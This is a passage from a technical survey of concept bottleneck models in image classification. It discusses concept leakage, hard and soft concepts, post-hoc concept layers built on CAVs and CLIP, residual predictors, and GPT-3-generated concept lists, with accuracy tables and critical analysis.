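| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard, concepts drawn separately | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, concepts drawn in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The fourth row is the clearest sign of leakage because the model gets the species right in 82.1% of photographs but the full concept list right in almost none. When Havasi and colleagues corrected concepts, the hard models and the soft independent model improved, but the soft sequential and joint models got worse and still made mistakes with every concept supplied. The joint models of 2020 had mostly improved under correction, so leakage doesn't always do this much damage.

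The table somewhat overstates the advantage of hard concepts. The soft independent model and the first hard model train their concept predictors towards the same goal, so something else must explain the gap between 48.1% and 68.0%. It is probably training length, since the hard model had 150 passes through the data and the soft one had 60. On a second dataset, of hospital records, both had 20 passes and tied at 38.7%. The hard models also used a two-layer label predictor on the birds, while the soft ones used a linear one. With the voted labels, getting all 112 concepts right amounts to recognizing the species. The figures of 81.4% and 81.7% are nearly equal, which suggests that the sequential predictor had largely learned the 200 lists.

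Hard concepts also can't supply information that the list lacks. For this, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no units, 100 of them for the birds. To tell whether a task needs one, they use mutual information: I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B, and is zero when the two are unrelated. Their completeness score is

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x),

the share of the available information about the label that the true concepts hold. A low score is a warning that concepts are missing. With the side channel, hard models trained on part of the concept list matched the accuracy of soft joint ones, and corrections still worked, though on the birds the first one or two groups of corrections helped less. A small additional network can average the side channel out when a user wants an answer based on named concepts only. The 2022 method for adding concepts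 to a finished network has a similar bypass.

The main drawback is computing time. By Havasi and colleagues' timings, training took about 53 minutes for a soft bird model and about four and a half hours for the sequential hard one. Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) présent a faster way to model how concepts depend on one another in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*. They leave an already trained CBM unchanged and add a module that predicts the covariances between the concepts' logits. If a user then raises one concept's logit, the standard formula for a conditional normal distribution shifts the others in proportion to their covariance with it. Training the module took about 12 minutes, on top of two hours for the CBM. The module raised species accuracy from 67.4% to 68.4%, and average accuracy over a series of corrections from 95.5% to 96.8%. They tested it only on the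 bird dataset, where the voted labels make concepts unusually dependent on one another.

### Two vectors per concept

Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, went the opposite way and gave each concept more room. For every photograph, their model computes two vectors for concept i, one for the case that the concept is present (ĉᵢ⁺) and one for the case that it is absent (ĉᵢ⁻), along with a probability p̂ᵢ. The label predictor receives the mixture

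ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢ ĉᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ) ĉᵢ⁻.

To correct the concept, a person sets p̂ᵢ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. Since the network computes both vectors from the photograph, the selected one still contains details about this particular animal. Setting "fur" to 1 would therefore no longer erase the differences between the cat and the dog in the earlier example. Some concepts are corrected at random during training, so the label predictor also learns from corrected inputs. Zarlenga and colleagues report accuracy competitive with or better than networks without concepts, and larger gains from correcting concepts than in standard CBMs.

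The method mainly keeps leakage from interfering with corrections and does nothing to reduce it. A reader can check p̂ᵢ, but the label predictor uses a vector whose coordinates are unnamed. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, tested a later version of the design on the birds. This version named the species correctly in 75.9% of photographs, against 70.8% for a soft joint CBM. But its oracle impurity score, which measures unintended information in the representations of single concepts, was higher, at 8.7 against 4.7. The vector's extra capacity is also a drawback when conditions change, as *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* found with shifted backgrounds.

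### Penalizing information about the input

Galliamov and colleagues' own remedy is a penalty that fits onto existing CBMs. With X for the input, Z for the network's features, C for the predicted concepts and Y for the label, training tries to maximize

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β I(X; C).

The first two terms become losses similar to the usual concept and label losses. The last term penalizes all the information that the concept scores contain about the input. One of the two versions estimates this term directly, and the other uses an entropy-based approximation. Neither needs more labels or a new architecture.

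On the birds, the directly estimated penalty lowered the soft joint model's impurity score from 4.7 to 2.0 and raised its species accuracy from 70.8% to 72.6%, still nearly 20 points below a black-box baseline. On a dataset of everyday objects, accuracy rose from 79.7% to 86.0%, close to the baseline's 86.6%. On animal photographs, there was little change.

The reason the penalty works is less clear. Galliamov and colleagues found that their plain CBMs carried less information about the input than the penalized versions, the opposite of what a penalty on I(X; C) should produce. They attribute this to plain CBMs compressing too much and losing useful detail along with the noise. They also tried six values of β and got inconclusive results. The formula can also favor label leakage. In the cat and dog example, the decimals add one bit to both I(X; C) and I(C; Y), so with β at 0.5, the value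 used in the experiments, the objective favors keeping them. The penalty can discourage scores from carrying details irrelevant to the label, but the objective rewards hidden information about the label more than it penalizes it.

### Measuring leakage

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that predicted concepts ĉ give about the label once the true concepts c are known:

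I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where H is the remaining uncertainty. To estimate it, they train one classifier to predict the label from c and a second to predict it from c and ĉ together, and subtract the second's average loss from the first's. For the cats and dogs, the first classifier can only toss a coin, with a loss of 0.693. A second classifier that reads the decimals perfectly has a loss of zero, so the leakage is 0.693, or one bit. The label predictor from the example, with its loss of 0.127, would put it at only 0.566. The estimate therefore depends on how good the classifiers are.

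Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure mainly on artificial data, in which they set the leakage to 30 different levels. The estimates mostly fell when the true leakage did, most reliably with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Some estimates were negative, although true leakage cannot be. First trials on joint CBMs with different values of λ went as expected, but the team had yet to test the measure on real data.

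The definition cannot detect leakage on the most popular dataset, because the true concepts, taken from the voted bird labels, already identify the species. H(y | c) is therefore zero, and so is the measured leakage, even for a model whose "wing color" score fully encodes the species. A definition for single concepts avoids this by counting task leakage when I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y), meaning that the predicted score for concept i reveals more about the label than its true value does. Inter-concept leakage is the same comparison with another concept Cⱼ in place of the label. The one-concept x-ray models of 2021 were a test of this kind, using prediction error instead of mutual information.

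### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues against trying to remove all leakage. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts loses accuracy, and people rarely accept a large loss to get an explanation. To avoid that loss, the missing information has to reach the label predictor another way. He calls leakage benign if the representations contain all the information about the label that the concepts lack, and if they keep the information about each concept in a known part, which a correction can replace without changing the rest.

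To encourage this, he adds a term to the training loss,

L_int = average of L_Y( f(g(x | C := c)), y ),

which is the label loss after replacing every concept with its true value. The label predictor then learns to take what it can from the true concepts and to use the other units for the remainder.

His main experiment keeps only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. An independent CBM classified the species correctly in 47.6% of photographs. A hybrid model with 500 extra unnamed units, trained with a strong weight on L_int, reached 73.3%, predicted the 22 concepts about as well, and improved when he corrected them. Without L_int, corrections did not improve large hybrids, joint CBMs, or embedding models trained without random corrections. Leakage can therefore ruin interventions, as Havasi and colleagues found, but L_int can prevent this, and adding it to an embedding model lengthened training by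 only about 10%.

He is less convincing on explanation. He compares the five largest weights per species in the hybrid and in the independent model, finds that 4.3 of the five match on average, and concludes that the two models use concepts in a similar way. But the hybrid's accuracy is about 26 percentage points higher, and the 22 concepts can't account for that. Much of the difference must come from the 500 unnamed units, whose weights may be individually small but add up to a large total. A list of the top five concepts would therefore omit what decided many of the hybrid's answers.

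He also writes that when the concept list is incomplete, a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either. But an incomplete list can fully explain why a hard CBM answered "cuckoo", because the model predicts the label from the listed concepts alone. What the list can't fully explain is why the bird is a cuckoo, which is a separate question. Someone who audits a model for forbidden or accidental cues needs to know why the model gave its answer. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may help a model exploit such cues, but treats this as a general problem of neural networks and leaves it aside.

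Another of his experiments shows that a model can respond well to true concept values even when its own concept scores are much less reliable. He picked 22 units in an ordinary network and trained it with L_int, but without any loss that tied those units to concepts. Replacing the units' values with true concept values still improved the network's answers, but the units' own values predicted the concepts with an AUC of only 0.81, against 0.94 for the independent CBM. (AUC is the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

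The two camps are closer in practice than their titles suggest. The side channel of Havasi and colleagues and the 500 units of the hybrid are both unnamed paths beside the concepts, and users can see that these paths exist. This is much better than giving users only scores such as "fur 0.98, tail 0.96", which can hide label information. Users can also test directly how much the answer depends on unnamed information by averaging out the unnamed path and measuring how far accuracy falls. Embedding models make this test harder because they mix named and unnamed information in the same vectors.

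## 2022: adding a concept layer to a finished network

To use the CBMs of 2020 and 2021, a hospital with a working classifier and an archive of images without concept labels would have to label the images and train a new network. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) leave the finished network unchanged and build a concept layer on top of its features. Their method relies on the concept activation vector (CAV), an earlier tool for inspecting networks.

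### Directions that stand for concepts

One can picture a photograph's features as a point in a space with many dimensions. If photographs of striped things tend to lie in one part of that space, a flat boundary can separate them from other photographs. The direction at right angles to the boundary then leads from "not striped" to "striped". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced such directions as CAVs. The procedure for stripes is:

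1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. In some experiments, Kim and colleagues used only 30 images from a search engine.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the features at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of features apart.
4. Keep the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary.

The network itself stays unchanged, and the photographs need not come from its training data.

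Kim and colleagues used these vectors to find out which concepts a finished network relies on. Let h_k be the network's score for class k as a function of the features f(x), and let v be the CAV, scaled to length 1. The quantity

S = ∇h_k(f(x)) · v

is positive if moving the features slightly in the "striped" direction raises the score. The share of zebra photographs with a positive S then measures how consistently stripes count towards "zebra".

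The procedure returns a vector for any two sets of images, even two random ones, so Kim and colleagues typically repeated the training 500 times with different random photographs and kept a concept only if this share differed consistently from one half. They also ranked photographs by their similarity to a CAV. The photographs of stripes most similar to the "CEO" vector showed pinstripes, and the photographs of neckties most similar to the "model women" vector all showed women. A CAV captures whatever distinguishes the examples from the random photographs, which may include more than the intended concept.

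### From directions to a label

In a post-hoc CBM, the prediction depends on the CAVs, which Kim and colleagues had used without changing the network's predictions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues start from a backbone f that outputs d features for each image. For each concept, they take 50 images that show it and 50 that don't, and train a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. The vector perpendicular to that boundary is the concept's CAV, cᵢ. The CAVs form the rows of a matrix C, the concept bank.

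The score of concept i measures how far the image's features extend along cᵢ:

f_C⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = ⟨f(x), cᵢ⟩ / ‖cᵢ‖²

To take invented numbers, an image with features (3, 1) and a concept with CAV (2, 0) give a score of 6/4 = 1.5.

The label predictor g is a linear layer on these scores, with weights w. For N concepts and K classes, training minimizes

E[ L(g(f_C(x)), y) ] + (λ / NK) · [ α‖w‖₁ + (1 − α)‖w‖₂² ],

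which is the average label loss plus the elastic net penalty, with α at 0.99 to favor a sparse layer. Only g learns anything at this stage. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, accordingly describe the post-hoc CBM as an ordinary CBM with a fixed set of concept directions and a concept loss of weight zero.

These scores are lengths, not probabilities, and the formula leaves out the SVM's threshold, so a user who wants to correct a concept score for a single photograph can't just enter 1 for "yes". The formula also scores each concept separately. Kim and colleagues point out that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have overlapping CAVs, so one feature of an image may raise both scores.

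The method needs only 11,200 labels for the 112 bird concepts, at 50 pairs per concept. A jointly trained CBM with the same frozen backbone needed about 20 times as many to reach similar accuracy. When given all the labels, the CBM did somewhat better, at 62.9% against 58.8%.

### Taking the concepts from text

Collecting 50 pairs of images per concept still takes work, and for many concepts no labeled dataset exists. If the backbone is CLIP's image encoder, CLIP's text encoder can supply the concept vectors instead. For example, the vector for stripes is the text encoder's output for the word "stripes".

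Yuksekgonul and colleagues took the words from ConceptNet, a public database that links everyday terms to one another. They looked up each class name and collected every term that ConceptNet connects to it by one of five relations: hasA, isA, partOf, HasProperty and MadeOf. A cat has whiskers and sharp claws, for example, a bumper is part of a truck, and a dog is a canine. This gave 206 concepts for CIFAR-10, 527 for CIFAR-100 and 822 for COCO-Stuff, a dataset of everyday scenes. (Other researchers soon asked the language model GPT-3 for concepts instead.)

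This shortcut requires CLIP or a similar model as the backbone, so it doesn't help the hospital that has its own classifier. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialist terms such as "blue whitish veil", a possible sign of melanoma. Some of the terms also nearly name the class being predicted. If a model identifies a dog from a high "canine" score, a reader learns little about what in the picture led to the prediction.

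### How much accuracy the concepts keep

The table gives accuracy for CIFAR and the bird images, AUC for the skin lesions, and mean average precision for COCO-Stuff. Mean average precision is high when a model ranks images that contain an object above those that don't.

| Task | Original model | Labeled concepts | ConceptNet concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.833 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.600 |
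| COCO-Stuff, 20 kinds of object | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.755 |
| Birds (CUB) | 0.612 | 0.588 | – |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 0.963 | 0.947 | – |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 0.821 | 0.736 | – |

On HAM10000, where the task is to tell malignant lesions from benign ones, a model using eight concepts scores within 0.016 of the original model. The concepts are visual signs associated with malignancy, so they suit the task unusually well, as did the findings used for knee x-rays in 2020. The weights also agree with medical knowledge. Blue whitish veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks count towards "malignant", while regular streaks and typical pigment networks count towards "benign". Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that the concept model matches the original on ISIC too, but it scores 0.736 against the original's 0.821, which is a clear loss.

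CIFAR-100 has the largest gap, at 18 points. Its 170 labeled concepts came from a general collection of objects, settings, textures and image qualities, such as "snow" and "blurriness", that was not designed for these hundred classes. The ConceptNet concepts recover eight of those points. They are both more numerous and more relevant to the classes, and this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either difference.

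A later experiment suggests that adding concepts doesn't help much by itself. In *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the ConceptNet model for CIFAR-100 with 440 concepts and got 53.8% accuracy. Following ConceptNet's links one step further increased the number of concepts to 1,175 and accuracy to 54.5%. Their 440-concept result is about six points below the 60.0% that Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported, so details of training and concept selection probably matter too.

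### The residual predictor

To recover the remaining accuracy, Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a residual predictor r, a second linear layer that reads the backbone's features directly. They train the concept model first, freeze it, and then fit r to correct its errors:

min over r of E[ L( g(f_C(x)) + r(f(x)), y ) ].

On CIFAR-100, this hybrid reaches an accuracy of 0.680 with the labeled concepts and 0.691 with the ConceptNet ones, compared with 0.701 for the original model. On the other datasets, it comes within about two points of the original.

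The recovered accuracy is not evidence that the concepts are good, because a hybrid could match the original model even with a useless concept bank. The concept scores are linear in the features f(x), and g is linear in the scores, so the whole hybrid is a linear classifier on f(x), like the original model's final layer. This means r can cancel g's contribution and reproduce the original model's weights.

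Training g first at least means that the label is predicted as well as possible from the concepts before r is added. A user can also drop r at any time to see how accurate the model is with concepts alone, which on CIFAR-100 takes accuracy back to 0.520 or 0.600. But while r is in use, someone who reads that "thorns" counts towards "rose" can't tell whether r adds to that effect or cancels it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that a concept's net effect may differ from its displayed weight.

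### Editing the whole model

Changing a weight in g affects every prediction, whereas an intervention affects only one photograph. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested whether such edits can remove a misleading cue. They used MetaShift, a dataset that groups photographs of an object by what else appears in them. In one scenario, every table in the training photographs appears with a dog, so the model may learn to treat "dog" as evidence for "table". In the test photographs, the tables appear with a cat instead.

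The simplest edit, pruning, sets the weight of "dog" for "table" to zero. A second version also rescales the remaining positive weights for "table", multiplying each by

1 + ‖w_pruned‖₁ / ‖w_remaining‖₁,

so that their total stays the same. If the weights were 3 for "dog", 2 for "wood" and 1 for "legs" (invented numbers), pruning would leave 2 and 1, and rescaling would double these to 4 and 2. Neither edit requires any photographs. For comparison, Yuksekgonul and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on photographs from the new setting. The table shows averages over ten scenarios.

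| | Unedited | Pruned | Pruned and rescaled | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 0.656 | 0.686 | 0.750 | 0.859 |
| With residual | 0.657 | 0.672 | 0.713 | 0.861 |

For the model without a residual, pruning and rescaling gave almost half the gain of fine-tuning, but the gain varied a lot between scenarios. Accuracy rose from 0.62 to 0.84, equal to fine-tuning, for cars that appeared with cats in training and dogs in the test. It did not change for beds that appeared with dogs in training and cats in the test.

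About two thirds of the average gain came from the rescaling. That part of the gain calls for some caution because the accuracies seem to cover only photographs of the affected class, since nearly all are multiples of 0.02 and each class had 50 test photographs. Larger weights for "table" make the model more likely to predict "table", which helps on photographs of tables but may lower accuracy on the other four classes.

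The hybrid gained only about 0.06 from the same edits, compared with 0.09 for the model without a residual. Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to r, which still contains information about the misleading concept after the concept's weight is pruned.

In these tests the researchers already knew which concept to remove. For a more realistic trial, they recruited 30 volunteers for a study aimed at machine-learning practitioners and researchers. Each volunteer worked through nine scenarios. In one, every keyboard photograph in the model's training data also showed a cat. For each scenario, the volunteer saw the ten ConceptNet concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and selected which to prune. On average, volunteers pruned 3.65 concepts per scenario and took about 34 seconds. They saw no accuracy figures until they had finished all nine.

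| | Accuracy on the affected class, concepts only |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.620 |
| Random pruning of as many concepts | 0.604 |
| Volunteers' pruning | 0.719 |
| Best pruning, chosen with test data | 0.740 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.824 |

Each of the 30 volunteers improved the model's average accuracy across the scenarios, and eight improved its accuracy in every scenario. Accuracy on the other classes doesn't seem to have fallen much. In a scenario with beds and dogs, accuracy on beds rose from 0.72 to 0.83, and accuracy over all five classes rose from 0.860 to 0.878, close to what it would be if the other four had stayed the same. The hybrid gained nearly as much as the model without a residual this time, from 0.642 to 0.736.

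The volunteers had help that a real user would lack, because the instructions named the affected class and suggested removing concepts that seemed unrelated to it. Anyone can also see that a cat is irrelevant to recognizing a keyboard, whereas a misleading clinical concept would be harder to spot on a list of plausible ones.

### How much the residual decides

If the predictions depend mostly on the residual r, the concept weights describe only a small part of the model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using the 170 labeled concepts, by comparing predictions with and without r. The predictions mostly agreed where the concept model had high confidence. Where r changed a prediction, the concept model had usually been wrong, with low confidence. They conclude that the residual changes predictions only when necessary.

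This is less reassuring than it sounds. On CIFAR-100, the hybrid classifies 16 more photographs in every hundred correctly than the concepts alone, so r must have changed at least 16 answers in a hundred. Those 16 are nearly a quarter of the hybrid's correct answers, and for them the concepts alone gave a different class. Training would also tend to produce the same pattern whatever the concepts were, because where the concept model is confident and right, its loss is already small and r can reduce it very little. Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that the residual may dominate when the concepts are insufficient.

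Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, developed this kind of comparison into a general measure for side channels, which include the residual predictor. They replace a side channel's output with a value that doesn't depend on the image, such as the average over the training data, and count how often the prediction stays the same:

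SIS = share of inputs x for which ŷ(x) = ŷ(x with the side channel disabled).

Debot and Marra measured the Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) of five designs, including the concept embedding models of Zarlenga and colleagues, but not the post-hoc hybrid. They used photographs of faces and a task of adding two handwritten digits. Models trained for accuracy alone scored low. This was true even on the digit task, where the concepts identify both digits and so determine the sum, and even when the label predictor was flexible enough to calculate it.

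A complete list of concepts may not be enough for a linear label predictor. If the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, no weighted sum of the two can separate "yes" from "no", so an accurate model has to use its side channel. Debot and Marra also found that penalizing disagreement between the two sets of predictions during training can reduce dependence on the side channel with little loss of accuracy. For a linear model on the face photographs, accuracy fell from 84.94% to 84.75%, and the largest weights for "young" shifted from unnamed units to concepts such as gray hair.

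Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure contributions to performance instead of agreement. They calculate a Shapley-type value for the concepts, φ_c, and one for the side channel, φ_s. Each averages how much that part improves the predictions when one adds it before the other part and when one adds it afterwards. Their measure, Concept Channel Importance, is

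CCI = φ_c / (φ_c + φ_s).

Randomly switching off the whole side channel during training makes the label depend more on the concepts. When that dependence is close to zero, correcting concepts has no effect on the label.

Kalampalikis and colleagues ask for a CCI above 0.5, which still leaves the side channel a large role. On small pictures of clothing with eight concepts, their model is right 92.4% of the time, compared with 60% for a linear classifier given the true concepts, so the side channel must account for roughly a third of the model's answers.

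The size of the side channel also affects how much correcting concepts helps. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained bird models with 22 concepts and either 20 or 500 unnamed residual units. Correcting the concepts improved the species prediction in the models with 20 units but, as in Espinosa Zarlenga's large hybrids, barely changed the accuracy in those with 500 unless training included a version of his L_int.

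Their design also addresses the problem that the pruning experiments had exposed, a residual that keeps information about a concept after a user has changed it. As in the module of Hoffmann and colleagues, a correction shifts the logits that vary with the corrected concept, which here include those of the residual units. When a user corrects all the concepts, the mean of the residual logits moves from μ_r to

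μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c),

where z_c holds the corrected concept logits, μ_c their predicted means, Σ_cc the covariances among the concepts and Σ_rc those between residual units and concepts. With 20 residual units and L_int, the model named the right species in 68.2% of photographs before any correction, against 49.0% for a similar model without a residual. With all 22 concepts corrected, it exceeded 90%. Marcou and colleagues caution that the learned covariances may be small, in which case a correction hardly changes the residual. Their model also needs concept labels throughout training, which the post-hoc method avoids.

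Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid side channels because they let part of the prediction bypass the concepts. Instead, they train an ordinary linear probe on the same backbone and add a loss term that pulls the concept model's outputs towards the probe's. Every prediction still passes through the concept scores, but the added loss can't supply information that the scores lack. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that language models can also suffer a large and lasting loss of capability when the residual is left out.

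### Giving the residual names

Shang and colleagues try to convert the residual into concepts. Theirs consists of a few extra vectors in CLIP's feature space, ten for CIFAR-10 and 15 for CIFAR-100. Each works like a concept vector that has no word attached. After training these vectors to improve the predictions, they replace them one at a time:

1. Remove one unnamed vector and add a new vector v to the named concepts. It starts at the average of the existing concept vectors, plus some noise.
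2. Train v to improve the label prediction while keeping it close to the text vectors of real words. The candidates are nouns and adjectives from a collection of image descriptions, and the extra loss is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between v and its five nearest candidates.
3. Adjust the unnamed vectors that are left, and repeat until none remains.

On CIFAR-100, the finished model has 387 concepts and an accuracy of 67.9%. In the same experiments, Yuksekgonul and colleagues' hybrid reached 66.8% and a linear probe 70.0%. The 15 new concepts may not explain the whole gain over the plain ConceptNet model's 53.8%, since Shang and colleagues also changed how they calculate and scale the concept scores. But on other datasets they report accuracy before and after adding the new concepts, and on one set of animal photographs it rose from 79.0% to 89.8%.

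The names given to the new concepts need checking. "Rough" helps to tell hawthorns from peaches, and a hawthorn's surface may well look rougher than a peach's. But "nectar", which helps to tell honeybees from dragonflies, is rarely visible in a photograph. Shang and colleagues explain that honeybees often gather nectar from flowers, so the score may simply respond to flowers. Such mismatches are possible because training optimizes each vector to be useful and only encourages it to be close to the nearest words. When Shang and colleagues gave the similarity loss a low weight, the new vectors ended up far from any word on the list.

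The gains were smaller for classes that differ only in fine details. On the bird dataset, accuracy rose from 59.9% to 62.4%, still well below the linear probe's 72.1%. Shang and colleagues suspect that common words can't capture such subtle differences, and suggest a specialized list of candidate concepts for each such task.

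## Late 2022: concepts written by GPT-3 and scored by CLIP

A language model can write a specialized list of concepts for almost any set of classes. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3 which features help to distinguish each class in a photo. For a hen, the answer might be its beak and feathers. CLIP then scored every description against the image, and the class with the highest average won:

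s(c, x) = (1/|D(c)|) Σ φ(d, x), summed over the descriptions d in D(c),

where D(c) is the list for class c and φ is CLIP's score. The method needs no training images. On ImageNet it was 3.2 to 4.5 points more accurate than scoring the class names alone, depending on the version of CLIP.

The texts that CLIP scored still contained the class names, as in "hen, which has a beak", and the names mattered far more than the descriptions. *Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing the names lowered accuracy from 63.5% to 3.9% on the bird dataset and from 71.5% to 23.4% on ImageNet. Class names alone gave 63.4% and 71.4%. GPT-3 also made mistakes because it was given only the class name. It described the taste and smell of jackfruit, and for "Vespa", which in ImageNet is a scooter, it described a wasp.

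### From 500 sentences to 50 concepts

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, built a CBM from GPT-3's descriptions and removed the class names. Their method, LaBo, has six steps:

1. Ask GPT-3 to describe each class's appearance, color, pattern and shape, and collect 500 sentences per class. For specialized datasets, add a word such as "flower" to the class name, because GPT-3 otherwise takes the flower "Bishop of Llandaff" for a bishop.
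2. Split the sentences into short phrases with T5, a smaller language model trained on 500 hand-split examples. "The hen is brown and has a white chest" becomes "brown" and "white chest".
3. Remove class names. "Leaves of the orange dahlia" becomes "leaves of the flower", and "a cake made of carrot" disappears from the list for carrot cake.
4. Select 50 concepts per class.
5. Score every image on every selected concept with CLIP.
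6. Train a linear layer from the scores to the classes.

GPT-3's sentences cost about $0.20 per class and took five minutes. That is about $40 for 200 bird species, whereas Shin and colleagues estimated that the human labels required more than 700 hours of work. But the human labels recorded what workers saw in each photograph, while GPT-3 describes only the species, so CLIP has to supply everything about the individual photograph. LaBo therefore needs CLIP or a similar model as its backbone, a restriction that Label-free CBM removed in 2023.

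### Choosing the concepts

A useful concept separates its class from the others, and a useful list doesn't repeat itself. To measure the first property, Yang and colleagues average CLIP's score for concept c over the training images of each class y. They divide each average by the sum over all classes, which gives shares p(y | c) that add up to 1. The concept's discriminability is the negative entropy of these shares,

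D(c) = Σ_y p(y | c) log p(y | c).

It is zero if the concept fits only one class, and −log N if it fits all N classes equally well.

The second property is coverage. Let S_y be all the candidates for class y, C_y the chosen ones, and φ(c₁, c₂) the cosine similarity between two concepts' CLIP text vectors. The full selection function is

F(C_y) = α Σ_{c ∈ C_y} D(c) + β Σ_{c₁ ∈ S_y} max_{c₂ ∈ C_y} φ(c₁, c₂).

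The second sum adds up each candidate's similarity to the chosen concept most like it, so it is high when the chosen concepts represent the whole list well.

With 250 candidates, there are about 10⁵³ ways to choose 50, far too many to check. Yang and colleagues use greedy search, which starts with an empty list and keeps adding whichever concept raises F the most. This works because F is submodular, meaning that returns diminish. If list A is part of a longer list B, then

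F(A + c) − F(A) ≥ F(B + c) − F(B).

The value a concept would add never rises as the list grows, so greedy search can't miss a pair of concepts that are worth little separately and a lot together. If a submodular function is zero for an empty list and never falls when a concept is added, greedy search reaches at least 63% of the best possible value. F can fall, because D(c) is never positive, but adding log N to every D(c) fixes this without changing which list of 50 is best.

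In this invented example, the cardinal has three candidate concepts, the tanager is the only other class, and α = β = 1. The two head concepts have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.3 to "red body".

| Candidate | Shares for cardinal and tanager | D | Value as first choice | Value added after "crest on head" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crest on head | 0.90, 0.10 | −0.33 | 1.87 | – |
| Pointed tuft on head | 0.85, 0.15 | −0.42 | 1.78 | −0.32 |
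| Red body | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.91 | 0.01 |

Greedy search picks "crest on head" first, with a score of −0.33 + (1 + 0.9 + 0.3) = 1.87. The tuft would have been nearly as good a first choice, but once the crest is chosen, adding the tuft improves coverage by only 0.1. "Red body" improves coverage by 0.7, so it is picked second, although it doesn't help separate the two species. The balance between α and β therefore matters a lot. Yang and colleagues tuned it for each dataset and settled on an α of ten million or more and a β between 0 and 15, probably because CLIP's average scores for different classes are so close together that D hardly varies.

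### A weighted average of concept scores

LaBo's label predictor is a linear layer with an unusual restriction. It passes the learned numbers W through a softmax, so that the weight of concept c for class y is

exp(W_yc) / Σ_c′ exp(W_yc′).

(The paper's text describes this normalization over concepts, although its printed formula sums over classes.) The weights for each class are all positive and add up to 1, so a class's score is a weighted average of concept scores. Black wings counted against a cardinal in the first section's example, but here they can only count in favor of other birds. Because no weight is zero, each of the 200 bird species' scores depends to some extent on all 10,000 concepts.

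Before training, the weights in W are set higher for the concepts GPT-3 wrote for each class. This initialization helps most when there are few training images. The softmax helps at every training set size. Without it, average accuracy drops from 63.0% to 52.7% with one training image per class, and from 85.7% to 81.3% with the full training set. A layer without the softmax could have learned the same weights, so the benefit must come from how the softmax affects training.

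### Accuracy on 11 datasets

Yang and colleagues tested LaBo on everyday objects, birds, flowers, aircraft, food, textures, human actions, skin lesions and satellite images. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Training images per class | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 51.69 | 65.13 | 72.33 | 77.38 | 81.53 | 87.38 |
| LaBo | 63.35 | 68.10 | 72.08 | 76.19 | 79.11 | 85.72 |

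LaBo is well ahead of the probe with one image and slightly behind from four images on. Yang and colleagues report that LaBo beats the probe by 1.5 points on average, but that lead depends on the one-image column. Over the other five columns, the probe is ahead by an average of half a point.

The probe is also a weak baseline when images are scarce, because it starts with no information about the classes, while LaBo starts with GPT-3's descriptions. CLIP can classify images using just the class names, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests this gave 71.4% accuracy on ImageNet without any training images. With the same version of CLIP, LaBo reached 51.1% with one training image per class and 68.5% with eight, and exceeded 71.4% only with 16.

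When all the training data is used, the concept layer lowers accuracy only slightly, if at all. LaBo reached 84.0% on ImageNet, compared with 83.9% for the probe, and 81.9% on birds, compared with 84.5%.

Yang and colleagues cite an early version of the post-hoc CBM paper and give its model's accuracy as 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 56.0% on CIFAR-100. The final version, by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, reports 83.3% and 60.0%. LaBo beats both sets of figures with 87.9% and 69.1%, but its lead on CIFAR-100 shrinks from 13 points to 9 against the final version, and it used 5,000 concepts on that dataset, compared with 527 for the post-hoc CBM. LaBo also matches the final version's hybrid model on CIFAR-100 without using a residual predictor.

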